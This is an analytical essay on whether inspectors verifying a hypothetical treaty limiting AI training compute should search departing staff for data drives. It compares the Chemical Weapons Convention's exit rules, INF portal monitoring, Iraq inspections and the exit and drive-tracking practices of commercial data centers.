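# Searching staff for data drives at an inspected AI facility

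## What inspectors would be looking for, and when people could carry it out

Suppose a treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, and one party suspects another of exceeding the limit at a particular data center. International inspectors reach the gate at seven in the evening, as the day shift goes home. Technicians, engineers, guards and cleaners are walking to their cars, most of them with a phone and a bag. The files that would settle the suspicion may still be on the servers, or they may be on a drive in one of the bags.

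An exit search is any check of people and their belongings as they leave a site, from a bag check or metal detector to a body search. In arms control, the question of exit searches arises in challenge inspections, in which one party to a treaty names a suspect site on another party's territory and inspectors go there at short notice. The usual model is Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which exempts people leaving the site from inspection. Equipment such as a chemical reactor vessel is too large to hide on a person, but a trained AI model is a set of files, which someone may be able to carry out on a data drive. The host (the inspected state together with the site's operator) would have a motive to try this.

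### Weights, checkpoints and training logs

The evidence inspectors look for depends on what the treaty bans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps in a computation) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before the treaty.

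Model weights are the numbers that a training run produces, and whoever has them can run the model. An undeclared set of weights would tell inspectors that somebody trained something. It would tell them less about how much computation went into it. A common rule of thumb for large language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of weights, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion weights passes 10²⁴ FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Inspectors holding the weights can count N, but they have to infer D, for instance from how well the model performs, and the host can dispute the inference.

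The host can also claim that the model is old. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and developers have publicly released the weights of many of them. Inspectors could check the host's claim using a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. If two hashes match, the files are identical, and nobody has to reveal their content. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because changing a single weight changes the hash.

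A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run. It holds the weights at that moment and often the extra data needed to resume training. A series of checkpoints is better evidence than finished weights, since it is hard to explain as anything other than training in progress. It can also be tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss the partial re-running of workloads, in which a verifier repeats part of a computation and compares the results. With two neighbouring checkpoints, the code and the data, a verifier could check whether training from the earlier checkpoint produces the later one. This would have to happen in a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

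The training log records details of the run such as its settings, start and end times, hardware and loss curve (the model's error as it falls over the course of training). For a limit in FLOP, this may be the most useful file, because inspectors can use it to calculate the total themselves. Under the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed, 10,000 of them would need about 28 hours. A log showing one training job on 10,000 such chips over two days would therefore put the run at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over a 10²⁴ limit.

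Anyone can edit a log, so it is most credible where it agrees with something harder to fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests power meters and similar sensors. Verifiers could use their readings to estimate a data center's total computation and compare it with what the operator declared.

### Keep, erase or move

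A violator who learns that inspectors are coming can keep the files where they are, erase them, or get them out of the building.

Keeping the files is a gamble that inspectors won't find them, and the odds may be decent, because a large data center stores a great many files and encryption makes their content unreadable. Part X also provides for managed access, which is negotiated access that lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The host may shroud computer equipment and log off computer systems, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with the suspicion. Computers are incidental at a chemical plant but are the main thing to inspect at a data center, so a treaty that copied these provisions unchanged would make keeping the files rather attractive.

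Erasing them destroys both the proof and the model. The loss depends on the size of the run. For a run just over the limit, it is about 280,000 chip-hours (28 hours on 10,000 H100s). A violator who still has the code and the data can repeat that run later, but that gives inspectors a second chance to catch them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take the same 10,000 chips nearly four months. Few violators would erase that much work just because they received an inspection notice.

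Erasing the data may not clear a violator. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Where such a registry exists and inspectors can trust it, a violator who wipes a four-month run must still account for four months of chip time.

Moving the files avoids both losses, if it works. The violator copies the model out, erases what remains, and lets the inspectors in. The treaty then fails in two ways, because the inspectors find no model and the banned model still exists somewhere they are not looking. The violator can send the files over a network, load servers onto a truck, or have an employee carry a data drive home.

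Exit searches address only data that people carry out of the building. They do nothing about files that stay inside, files that no longer exist, or copies sent to another site a month before anyone asked for an inspection. They matter most for the largest runs, which a violator would least want to erase, provided that a person can still carry a model of that size.

### How much time the host has

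Scher and colleagues based their draft's challenge inspections on Part X, so the Part X timetable is a reasonable working template. The timetable starts when the head of the inspectorate tells the inspected state which site the inspectors want to see. That must happen at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the point of entry into the country. The other deadlines run from that arrival, and several concern the perimeter, the agreed line around the site where inspectors monitor the exits.

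| Hours after notice, if notice is the minimum 12 hours | Hours after the team reaches the point of entry | Latest time for each step under Part X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | The inspected state learns the location of the site |
| 12 | 0 | The team reaches the point of entry |
| 24 | 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | 24 | The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another; at declared sites, the team reaches the perimeter |
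| 48 | 36 | At all other sites, the team reaches the perimeter and starts monitoring the exits |
| 120 | 108 | The host gives the team access inside the perimeter |

With the minimum notice, up to 48 hours can pass between the warning and an inspector first watching the gate. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record anything that leaves. For the next 24, the host keeps the record unless it lets members of the inspection team do so. That record consists of traffic logs, photographs or video of vehicles, so it doesn't include employees who leave on foot. If the site works in eight-hour shifts, six shifts will have gone home before the inspectors arrive, and the shift in the opening scene is the seventh.

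Once at the perimeter, the team may log, photograph and film the exit traffic, and it may go round the perimeter under escort to check for other ways out. It needs the host's agreement to use sensors at the exits. Part X then allows up to 72 hours of negotiation at the site over where the perimeter should run, and the team may have to wait outside until that ends.

These are outer limits, and the deadlines for declared facilities are shorter. The team must be at the perimeter within 24 hours of reaching the point of entry, and at most types of declared site the briefing before access may last no more than three hours. The team would therefore reach the gate within 36 hours of the notice and get inside within 39. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to declare every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, so the shorter deadlines would presumably apply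 to a known data center, but not to a hidden one. Scher and colleagues also expect inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, at least in the early years. Inspectors who already work at a site could watch its gate from the first hour, if the rules let them.

Other features of the draft lengthen the warning. An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, must approve challenge inspections by consensus. If the suspect site is in one of those two countries, its government would have to vote on the inspection and so would learn of the request before any formal notice. The 12 hours could easily turn into days for the two states with the most advanced AI industries.

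### Where proposals for AI inspections stand

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force provides for such inspections, and diplomacy has not come close to producing one. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

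The closest proposal to on-site inspection is domestic. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that legislation should place independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). These evaluators would examine models and how companies handle them, but they would not be agents of a rival state with a mandate to prove a violation.

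The verification literature covers on-site inspection in general terms. The summary of Scher and Thiergart's report describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. It also mentions strong security to keep model weights from leaving a data center, without explaining what this would mean for staff. The summary by Baker and colleagues lists six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. The draft treaty has a rule on storage devices, but it applies to inspectors, who may not take any device or data away from a facility where they oversee training. Neither summary sets rules for searching staff, and neither do the draft's articles on training and on the siting of chips. The three views on exit searches are therefore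 a reconstruction from treaty texts, security practice and verification proposals.

One view is that inspectors should leave people alone, as they do under Part X, because the evidence they could find would not justify the harm to rights and goodwill from searching bodies and private belongings. Another is that they should search people on the way out, since the evidence may be small enough to carry and workers at some sensitive sites already go through such checks every day. A third is that they should focus on the servers, ports and network links inside the building, so that nobody can copy the data onto a drive without their knowing.

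## The case against searching people who leave

Opponents of searching staff can point to a rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 190 states have accepted. Under paragraph 30 of Part X, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, people and personal passenger vehicles leaving the site are "not subject to inspection", and neither are people and vehicles entering it.

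Paragraph 29 does give inspectors the right to inspect other departing vehicles, although managed access lets the host keep part of a load covered. At a data center, inspectors could therefore look into a truck full of servers, while a technician could drive past them with a box of drives in her own car.

Even without paragraph 30, Part X would restrict exit searches. Paragraph 31 lets exit monitoring continue throughout the inspection, provided that it doesn't unreasonably hamper or delay the site's normal operation. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional inspection of a chemical complex with about 600 workers, most of them on two shifts. If half of those workers left at once through one gate, and two inspectors each spent a minute on every person they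 checked, the last worker would get out after two and a half hours, which a host could fairly call an unreasonable delay.

Under paragraph 45, inspectors must work in the least intrusive manner that still lets them accomplish their mission effectively and in time. They should start with the mildest procedures they find acceptable and go further only as they deem necessary. This puts the possible steps in order without forbidding any of them. Inspectors looking for something that fits in a bag could argue that they need to check bags because checking trucks will never find it, but paragraph 30 rules out this argument.

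### How the exemption got into the treaty

The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, wrote the convention. In July 1991 the United States presented the conference with proposals for challenge inspections, which the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia co-sponsored, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. By January 1992 the negotiators had a draft text on exits but still disagreed about much of it. The chemical weapons committee's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1992) that month puts disputed wording in square brackets, including the exemption for people and a rival sentence next to it. Under the rival sentence, no traffic could enter or leave by land, water or air unless inspectors had the chance to check its contents.

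The alternative sentence would have been a drastic rule for a working factory. But it isn't clear that it would have allowed inspectors to search people's pockets, since "traffic" with "contents" sounds more like vehicles than people on foot. In January 1992, then, one side wanted to exempt people explicitly, and the other wanted to check all traffic but didn't mention body searches.

The exemption had its final wording five months later, as paragraph 30 of the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), which the committee's chairman presented on 22 June. Several related provisions changed over the same period.

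| Provision | January 1992 draft | June 1992 draft and final text |
|---|---|---|
| People leaving | Exempt in one bracket; a rival bracket covers all traffic | Exempt |
| Cars leaving | "Passenger vehicles" exempt, in the same bracket as people | Only "personal passenger vehicles" exempt |
| Other vehicles leaving | No agreed right to inspect them | Inspectors may inspect them under managed access |
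| Deadline for the host to document vehicle exits | 24 hours, in brackets | 12 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
| Sensitive papers | Host may remove them from offices and secure them in safes | Host may remove them from offices |

The changes look like a trade, though they don't prove that delegations struck one. States that wanted strict control of the exits got an earlier record of vehicles, a right to inspect trucks and a narrower exemption for cars, and the other side got the exemption for people. The name of the procedure was also a compromise. The January draft offered "securing the site" and "exit monitoring" as alternatives, and the final text uses the stricter name, "securing the site", but defines it as exit monitoring.

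It is harder to establish who wanted the exemption. The January draft doesn't attribute its brackets to anyone. A footnote in it cites the American proposals of July 1991 as the outline of the managed access approach, so the United States and its co-sponsors may have written the exemption too, but that is a guess. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) names the people who ran the talks. The committee's chairman, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, first led the negotiations on challenge inspections. On 9 June Michael Weston of the United Kingdom took over, with the ambassadors of Pakistan and France as "main advocates".

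After June, anyone who disliked paragraph 30 had little chance of changing it. In a statement in the same report, Mexico's delegation recalled how difficult it had been for some delegations to accept even the smallest change to the challenge inspection rules.

### Reasons on record and reasons inferred

Neither draft gives a reason for exempting people. The January draft has dozens of footnotes recording delegations' views on other points, but none on this sentence, and the June draft prints it without comment. The Conference on Disarmament's report records that von Wagner, presenting the finished convention in August, described a balance between credible verification and the protection of national security. That is the closest thing to a recorded reason, but it applies to managed access as a whole and doesn't explain why inspectors may search a departing truck but not a guard's bag. Paragraph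 41 mentions a state's constitutional obligations on searches and seizures, but it concerns access inside the perimeter.

The usual explanation is an inference that searching pockets would be pointless because a militarily useful quantity of chemical agent doesn't fit in one. The treaty's thresholds lend this some support. Under the June draft, a plant that synthesises chemical agent counts as a chemical weapons production facility only if it can make at least a tonne a year. Negotiators concerned with quantities that large had good reason to watch trucks, trains and barges.

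However, size can't fully explain paragraph 30, which also exempts private cars. A car can carry several hundred kilograms, enough for a few artillery shells or a couple of drums. If the negotiators had cared only about what people could smuggle out, they would have let inspectors open car boots. They must have had other concerns, most likely workers' privacy and disruption to the site. Reciprocity probably mattered too, because any state that wrote a rule for searching other countries' workers had to expect foreign inspectors to use it on the staff of its own laboratories and military bases.

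A chemical weapons site is also difficult to clean. Someone who walks out with a flask of nerve agent leaves the reactor, the pipework and the contaminated soil behind. Part X lets inspectors take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent at the perimeter, and negotiate for more samples inside. The exemption for people therefore did little to hinder the inspectors, since most of the evidence could not leave with the staff.

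Later practice fits this reading. Tucker describes a workshop with a fictional mandate that requires the team leader to request cargo manifests for all departing commercial and military vehicles and negotiate to inspect the cargo bays of everything that leaves. The mandate also covers site records and staff interviews. It contains nothing about bags or clothing, although it was for a team of 30 inspectors who suspected secret production of chemical weapons.

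Perhaps the best argument against searching people is that it could damage goodwill. Tucker also reports from British trial inspections that tension rises when either side is too pushy or too defensive, and that the host should treat the inspection as a cooperative effort. By the time of the workshop in 2002, the convention had been in force for five years and no state had requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States had accused Iran of violations and Cuba had accused the United States. The participants thought that one or two inspections a year would be healthy, and feared that the procedure was no longer seen as normal. If states are already reluctant to request an inspection of buildings, they would probably be more reluctant if it included searching people.

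### Missiles at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a clearer example of the logic of size. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To check that production had stopped, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories for as long as 13 years. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets watched one at Magna in Utah. This was called portal monitoring.

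Votkinsk was a difficult case because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. The American inspectors had to make sure that nobody shipped an SS-20 as an SS-25. They could measure and weigh vehicles at the gate, and further inspect any that were large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage. For SS-25 canisters, they also had an X-ray scanner that could image part of the missile inside.

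An SS-20 was about 16 metres long and weighed about 37 tonnes, so the inspectors had no reason to check the workers who walked past them every day, or most of the vans.

Opponents of these searches can cite the INF Treaty as a successful regime under which no one was searched. But its negotiators arrived at that result by working out the smallest object that would reveal a violation and setting the checks accordingly. If the smallest such object at an AI facility is a data drive, the same method would require checking bags and pockets.

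### What changes when the item is data

The argument from size fails for any model that fits on small storage media. The argument from residue is also weaker for models than for materials that contaminate soil, because a violator who copies a model onto a drive and thoroughly overwrites the original leaves no trace of the weights on the servers.

Some evidence could remain, though, in power readings or a registry of chip use. If those records can prove a violation without the model, inspectors have much less need to search anyone, and the case for the exemption is nearly as strong as it was for chemicals. If they can't, the files may be the only proof, and letting people carry them out would weaken the inspection far more than it did in 1992.

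The provisions on documents make this worse. Paragraph 48 allows the host to shroud equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers from offices. In the January draft, the host was to secure the papers in safes, which would presumably have kept them on the site, but the final text specifies no destination. Under paragraph 30, an employee could walk out with the papers in a briefcase, and the inspectors would have no right to look at them. The host would still have to try to show that the papers were irrelevant, but inspectors could easily overlook a folder that had already left the building. This gap is small at a chemical plant but serious at a data center, where documents and files are most of the evidence.

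Searching for data is more invasive than searching for chemicals. A swab for traces of nerve agent reveals almost nothing about a person's private life. To find out whether a phone holds part of a model, someone has to examine its contents, which may include years of messages, photographs and medical records. The concerns about privacy and goodwill are at least as strong for data as they were for chemicals.

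The host can also make exit searches irrelevant. Under the Part X timetable, a violator may have time to get the drive out before any inspector reaches the gate. In the workshop scenario that Tucker describes, the host told all the workers to stay at home during the inspection and explained that this would make it easier for the inspectors to move around. A guilty host could do the same, and the inspectors would have nobody to search at the gate.

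A search for data therefore does both more good and more harm. The nature of the item more or less justified the exemption for missiles and bulk chemicals, but it does not for data. The exemption now has to rest on the harm that searches do and on doubts about whether they would work. Whether they would work is an empirical question that the drafters of Part X never had to settle.

### Document searches in Iraq

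UN inspectors in Iraq did look for documents, and twice in the 1990s this led to well-known confrontations. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council sent inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and from a new body, the UN Special Commission.

In September 1991 a team under David Kay of the IAEA searched buildings in Baghdad for records of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. On 23 September Iraqi officials took back papers that the team had found, and later returned only some of them. The next day, at another building, the inspectors refused to give up the documents and film they had collected. Iraqi forces kept 44 people in the car park for four days. Iraq then let them leave with the material, on the understanding that both sides would draw up an inventory.

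The Iraqi case shows the value of documents, since the papers described work on a bomb that Iraq had denied. But it is a poor precedent for exit searches, because the inspectors found the documents inside the buildings, and the host tried to stop the inspectors from taking evidence out through the gate.

A closer example is from 25 September 1997, when Diane Seaman, a biologist with the Special Commission, led an unannounced visit to a laboratory in Baghdad. She went in by a back way, ran into men trying to leave with briefcases, and seized the briefcases. They held papers on biological testing on the letterhead of the Special Security Organization, an agency that protected the Iraqi leadership. When inspectors tried to follow up the find that night, Iraqi guards blocked their way.

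In this case, an inspector stopped officials who were carrying documents out of a site in hand luggage. She met them on their way out because nobody had warned the laboratory. With 12 hours' notice, the briefcases would probably have been gone before she arrived. The episode shows that people under inspection do try to walk out with evidence, but it is a poor guide to how often a routine check at a gate would catch them.

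The inspectors in Iraq also had powers that a treaty inspectorate wouldn't have. Security Council Resolution 707 of August 1991, which was binding on Iraq under the UN Charter, demanded immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any areas, facilities, equipment, records and means of transport they wished to inspect. Iraq had just lost a war, its oil exports were under embargo until it disarmed, and it faced the threat of renewed air strikes if it refused. But the resolution does not mention searches of people. Taking a briefcase of papers fits under "records" more easily than patting down the man carrying it.

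Inspectors under Part X have to give notice, work under escort and negotiate their access. They can report a refusal, but no standing Security Council order backs them. Such an order is hardly conceivable for the United States and China, the countries that matter most in AI, because either can veto it.

### Could the host agree to more?

Paragraph 27 allows the inspection team and the inspected state to agree on additional procedures for monitoring the exits. It mentions sensors, random selective access (inspecting a sample instead of everything) and sample analysis. The list is explicitly open-ended, so the two sides could in principle add a metal detector or a bag check.

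Whether they could apply it to people is a matter of interpretation. A lawyer for the host would reply that paragraph 30 is specific and unconditional, and that a specific rule normally prevails over a general one. The drafting history gives this reply some support. The January draft put the exemption for people directly after the list of possible procedures, in the same numbered paragraph, which suggests that the drafters meant the exemption to limit the list.

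A lawyer for the inspectors could answer that paragraph 30 only exempts people from mandatory inspection. If the exemption exists for the benefit of the inspected state, that state can waive it, just as it may let inspectors see more of a building than managed access requires. This seems the better reading, since it makes little sense for a treaty on verification to prevent a willing state from proving its innocence. The waiver would still need a basis in domestic law, because the staff are not parties to the agreement and their government may have no power to consent on their behalf.

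In practice, inspectors can ask for exit searches and hosts can refuse them. An innocent host might accept, especially if it wants to end the inspection quickly and a bag check would help, but a guilty host would refuse and cite paragraph 30. The inspectors could note the refusal in their report, since the January draft already had them assess the host's cooperation, but they would find it hard to fault a state for using an exemption written into the treaty. A refusal would be more suspicious if most hosts routinely agreed to searches.

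If negotiators copied these paragraphs unchanged into an AI treaty such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, paragraph 27 would let inspectors search bags and pockets mainly at sites where the host had nothing to hide. To allow searches at the other sites, negotiators would have to rewrite the exemption.

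## The case for searching: what data centers already do

Negotiators who wanted to rewrite the exemption would have to explain why a technician should pass through a metal detector just because a foreign government suspects her employer. Their simplest answer is that she may already do so, because cloud companies worry that an employee could walk off with a drive full of customers' data. If staff already accept checks that protect customers, inspectors would be asking for something familiar, and the host would struggle to call it degrading or impractical.

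The case for searching staff depends on what data centers already do at their exits, and on whether a check that suits an employer would also work for an inspector.

### Microsoft's procedure

According to Microsoft, a technician who needs to replace a failed part in one of its data centers must first request access and give a business reason. A manager approves the request for a limited time and a limited part of the building. The technician enters the fenced campus through a guarded gate, passes security officers at the building entrance and identifies herself with two factors, one of them biometric. At the server floor she goes through full-body metal detection. Microsoft lets her bring only approved devices because of the risk that unauthorized data could enter or leave. Cameras film the front and back of every rack while she works.

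On her way out, she goes through full-body metal detection again at the edge of the floor, then a final checkpoint at the building exit. On its cloud blog, Microsoft calls this last step "an additional security scan". Neither description covers whether guards open bags or what they do when the metal detector goes off.

The second metal detection, at the exit, matters most to the case for searching. A company might screen people entering to keep out weapons or tools, but screening them as they leave a room full of servers makes sense mainly if they might be taking hardware with them.

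The rules on devices would also help an inspector, up to a point. Microsoft says in its account of how it manages equipment that it does not use USB flash drives or external hard drives to run its services, so a guard who finds one on a departing technician has good reason to ask about it. But Microsoft appears to let visitors keep their phones in server rooms for emergency calls and notes, although they may not take photos or plug the phones into equipment. Phones can store data too, so inspectors would want to remove this exception.

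### Amazon, Google and AI training sites

Amazon reveals less about searches. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, says in *Data Center Controls* that everyone leaving a server room must scan a badge, and that an alarm alerts security staff if someone doesn't. The document doesn't mention searching people or bags. Fortune (2015) listed metal detectors among the equipment at the three barriers around Amazon's server rooms, but didn't say whether they screened people entering or people leaving.

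Google includes metal detection in its list of security measures, again without saying whether it screens people entering or leaving. Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* describes six layers of protection, from the fence to the room where staff crush old drives, but doesn't mention an exit search. ServeTheHome's *The 6 Layers of Google GCP Data Center Security*, an article about a video that Google released, describes metal detectors that screen people leaving to stop them from removing hardware. ServeTheHome had also heard from industry sources that Amazon's arrangements were similar, and called Amazon more tight-lipped than Google.

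None of these companies' descriptions singles out sites built to train AI, where a banned run would most likely take place. The nearest evidence on such sites is *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It compares widely used security standards with the needs of single-owner data centers built to train the most advanced models. It concludes that the standards were not designed for such sites, so operators either treat the sites as ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls. The foundation expects foreign states and insiders to go after model weights. That threat gives operators a strong motive to check people as they leave, though not all of them necessarily do.

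### Following a drive from delivery to destruction

A bag check is more useful if inspectors know which drives should be in the building, and large operators keep detailed records of that. When a component arrives at a Microsoft data center, staff check it against the delivery ticket, scan it into an inventory and give it a unique tag. Google tracks every hard drive by barcode from acquisition to destruction, according to *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020), an employee's account of touring a Google site. If a drive fails a performance test, staff remove it from the inventory and wipe it in a separate area. Google's procedure includes two independent checks of the wiping, and any drive that doesn't pass is shredded on site.

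At Microsoft, the system's owner must authorise removing a drive from the building, two members of the operations team supervise the removal, and the drive travels in a container with a tamper-proof seal. Amazon keeps storage media that held customer data under its own control until it has securely decommissioned them.

For the last step, Microsoft and Amazon both cite SP 800-88, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to getting rid of stored data. The current edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), replaced one from 2014. NIST's draft *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), published two months before the final text, sets out three methods. Clearing typically means overwriting the drive with ordinary commands, which protects against simple attempts at recovery. Purging prevents recovery even by the best laboratories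 but may leave the drive usable. Destroying the drive also prevents such recovery and makes the drive unusable.

One way to purge an encrypted drive is to delete its key, which makes the data unreadable. NIST calls this cryptographic erase and notes that it typically takes a fraction of a second. A host that had copied a model out could erase the originals this way as the inspectors arrived, and every drive would still be in its slot with the right serial number.

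The same draft recommends a certificate for each drive that records its serial number, the method and tool used, and the name, position and signature of the person who verified the result, along with the date and place. Inspectors could compare those dates with the date of their notice. If an operator normally wipes 20 drives a day and wiped 900 on the day the notice arrived, the inspectors would want an explanation.

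NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls with three baselines, or sets of controls, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. Control PE-16, which appears in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 LOW PE-16*, requires an organisation to authorise the components that enter and leave a facility and keep records of them. MP-6 and MP-7, which CSF Tools' *MP* reproduces, require it to sanitize media before disposal and to restrict or prohibit certain types of media on its systems. All three controls are in the low baseline, so they apply even to systems where a breach would do little damage.

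The control closest to an exit search is PE-3(2), which calls for security checks at the perimeter "for exfiltration of information or removal of system components". *PE-3(2): Physical Access Control* lets organisations decide how extensive, frequent and random these checks should be. However, Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, does not list the control in any baseline. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that AI sites start from the high baseline, but that baseline alone would not require an operator to check anyone on the way out.

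### How an inspector could find a missing drive

With these records, an inspector can do a subtraction:

missing = received − installed − in storage − shipped out − destroyed

Suppose a site has received 50,000 drives. If 46,200 are in the racks, 2,100 are in storage, 300 have gone to other sites and the operator has destruction certificates for 1,390, then ten are missing. Inspectors can identify those ten by serial number, and the inventory may show where someone last scanned them. The missing drives don't prove a violation, since a clerk may have forgotten to file some certificates, but inspectors can ask the operator about those specific drives.

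A dishonest operator would list the ten as installed. The team would then have to compare the list with the racks, and if time was short it might check a random sample. The chance of hitting at least one missing drive is roughly

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

where N is the number of drives on the list, n the size of the sample and m the number missing. A sample of 1,000 from a list of 46,210 would expose at least one of the ten about 20% of the time. If only one drive were missing, the chance would be about 2%. Scanning every drive by hand, at ten seconds each, would take one person about 128 hours. The servers could report the serial numbers of their own drives much faster, but then the inspectors would be trusting the host's software.

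Other records could narrow the search. Microsoft logs when people enter and leave, and it keeps surveillance recordings for at least 90 days unless local law requires otherwise. Google describes software that reports when someone inserts a physical device into a machine.

| Record | What an inspector could learn from it | How a dishonest host could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery tickets and shipping logs | Which drives officially came in and went out | Take delivery of some drives off the books |
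| Asset inventory | Where each tagged drive should be | List a missing drive as installed |
| Disposal certificates | Who wiped or destroyed a drive, how and when | Sign a certificate for a drive that still exists |
| Entry and exit logs | Who was inside when a drive disappeared | Edit the log or lend someone a badge |
| Camera footage | Who handled a rack and what they carried | Delete the footage or block the camera |
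| Device alerts | When someone plugged in a drive | Switch off the alerts |

Unlike any search at the gate, these records cover the time before the inspectors arrived. If the host handed it over, Microsoft's footage would cover the 48 hours of warning that a host can have under Part X, and nearly three months before that. A gap in the footage that began when the notice arrived would itself be suspicious.

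But an inventory covers only the operator's own drives. If an employee brings a portable drive from home, copies a model onto it and takes it home, the inventory will still show no missing drives. Inspectors would have to find the drive by searching the employee, or rely on controls that prevent the copying.

Some security systems could also destroy the evidence. At Google, if sensors detect that someone has opened a secure rack and then the casing of a machine, the affected workloads can immediately wipe their sensitive data. SP 800-53 includes remote wiping as an optional control, according to Open Security Architecture. An inspector who opened a rack to read a serial number might trigger such a system, so the team would need the host to disable it first.

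### What auditors check

The evidence so far is mostly what the companies say about themselves. Amazon gives the most detail on outside checks. AWS's *Data Layer* says that external auditors examine the company on more than 2,600 requirements over the year. Depending on the certification, they may interview employees about the disposal of storage media, test the disposal, watch camera feeds, observe entrances and examine electronic locks. This is still Amazon's own account of its auditors, and it doesn't mention searches of people.

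Microsoft's blog post mentions certification under internationally recognised standards but doesn't connect any of them to the metal detectors. An auditor working from one of the SP 800-53 baselines would have no reason to test exit checks, because none of the baselines includes PE-3(2). Outside auditors are therefore more likely to confirm drive disposal and door locks than the metal detectors that the case for searching relies on.

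Some of the descriptions may also be out of date. Google last updated its two technical descriptions in May and June 2024. Amazon refers to "techniques detailed in NIST 800-88", but the 2025 edition of that document, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, leaves nearly all techniques to other standards, according to NIST's announcement. Negotiators who want to cite exit searches as normal practice should first watch staff leave at the end of a few shifts.

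### When the operator gives the orders

A more serious problem is that these checks protect the operator from its staff, but in a treaty violation the operator may have told the technician to take the drive. The guard at the metal detector works for the operator, and so do the people who approve devices, watch the cameras and keep the logs. Microsoft requires two people to supervise the transport of storage media, which makes theft harder for a lone employee, but management could get around this rule by instructing both people.

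The checks might still help. To get one drive past them, an operator may need the technician, the guards at two exits and the supervisor in the control room to cooperate, and any of them could later talk to inspectors. The whistleblower programs that Baker and colleagues propose work better when more people know about a violation. But the operator can limit how many people know. If a manager writes a ticket for a routine shipment and seals the drive in a transport case, the guards see valid paperwork and let the case through without knowing what is inside.

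The operator may be innocent. A group of employees might run a banned training job without the company's knowledge, or a government might recruit a few of the company's staff. In those cases the operator's own searches would work roughly as intended, and the inspectors could learn a lot from its records. But the inspectors won't know at the start whether the operator is involved.

Even honest guards mostly watch the doors. *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), advises owners to consider whether someone could pass material out through a small duct, and suggests covering such ducts with mesh. A host knows its ducts far better than newly arrived inspectors do.

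Google has dealt with a milder form of this problem. It keeps some of its servers in data centers run by other companies, where it operates its own metal detectors, cameras and biometric checks independently of the operator. An inspectorate could ask for the same arrangement, with its own people and detectors at the exit next to the host's guards. That would help against a guard who deliberately lets a drive through, but not against exits the inspectors don't know about. However, Google is a paying customer and can presumably move its servers if the operator refuses. Inspectors would depend on the treaty for their place at the exit, and their detectors would be there because somebody suspects the host.

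### The people who never enter a server room

Most people who work on AI models don't need to go near the servers. According to the title of Wong's article, one percent of Google employees get to visit a data center, and ServeTheHome notes that some people who work at these facilities have never been on the server floor. Microsoft's final security check would screen anyone leaving the data center building, but a researcher in another city who has permission to download a model checkpoint over the company network can copy it onto a drive at her desk without passing through any of these detectors.

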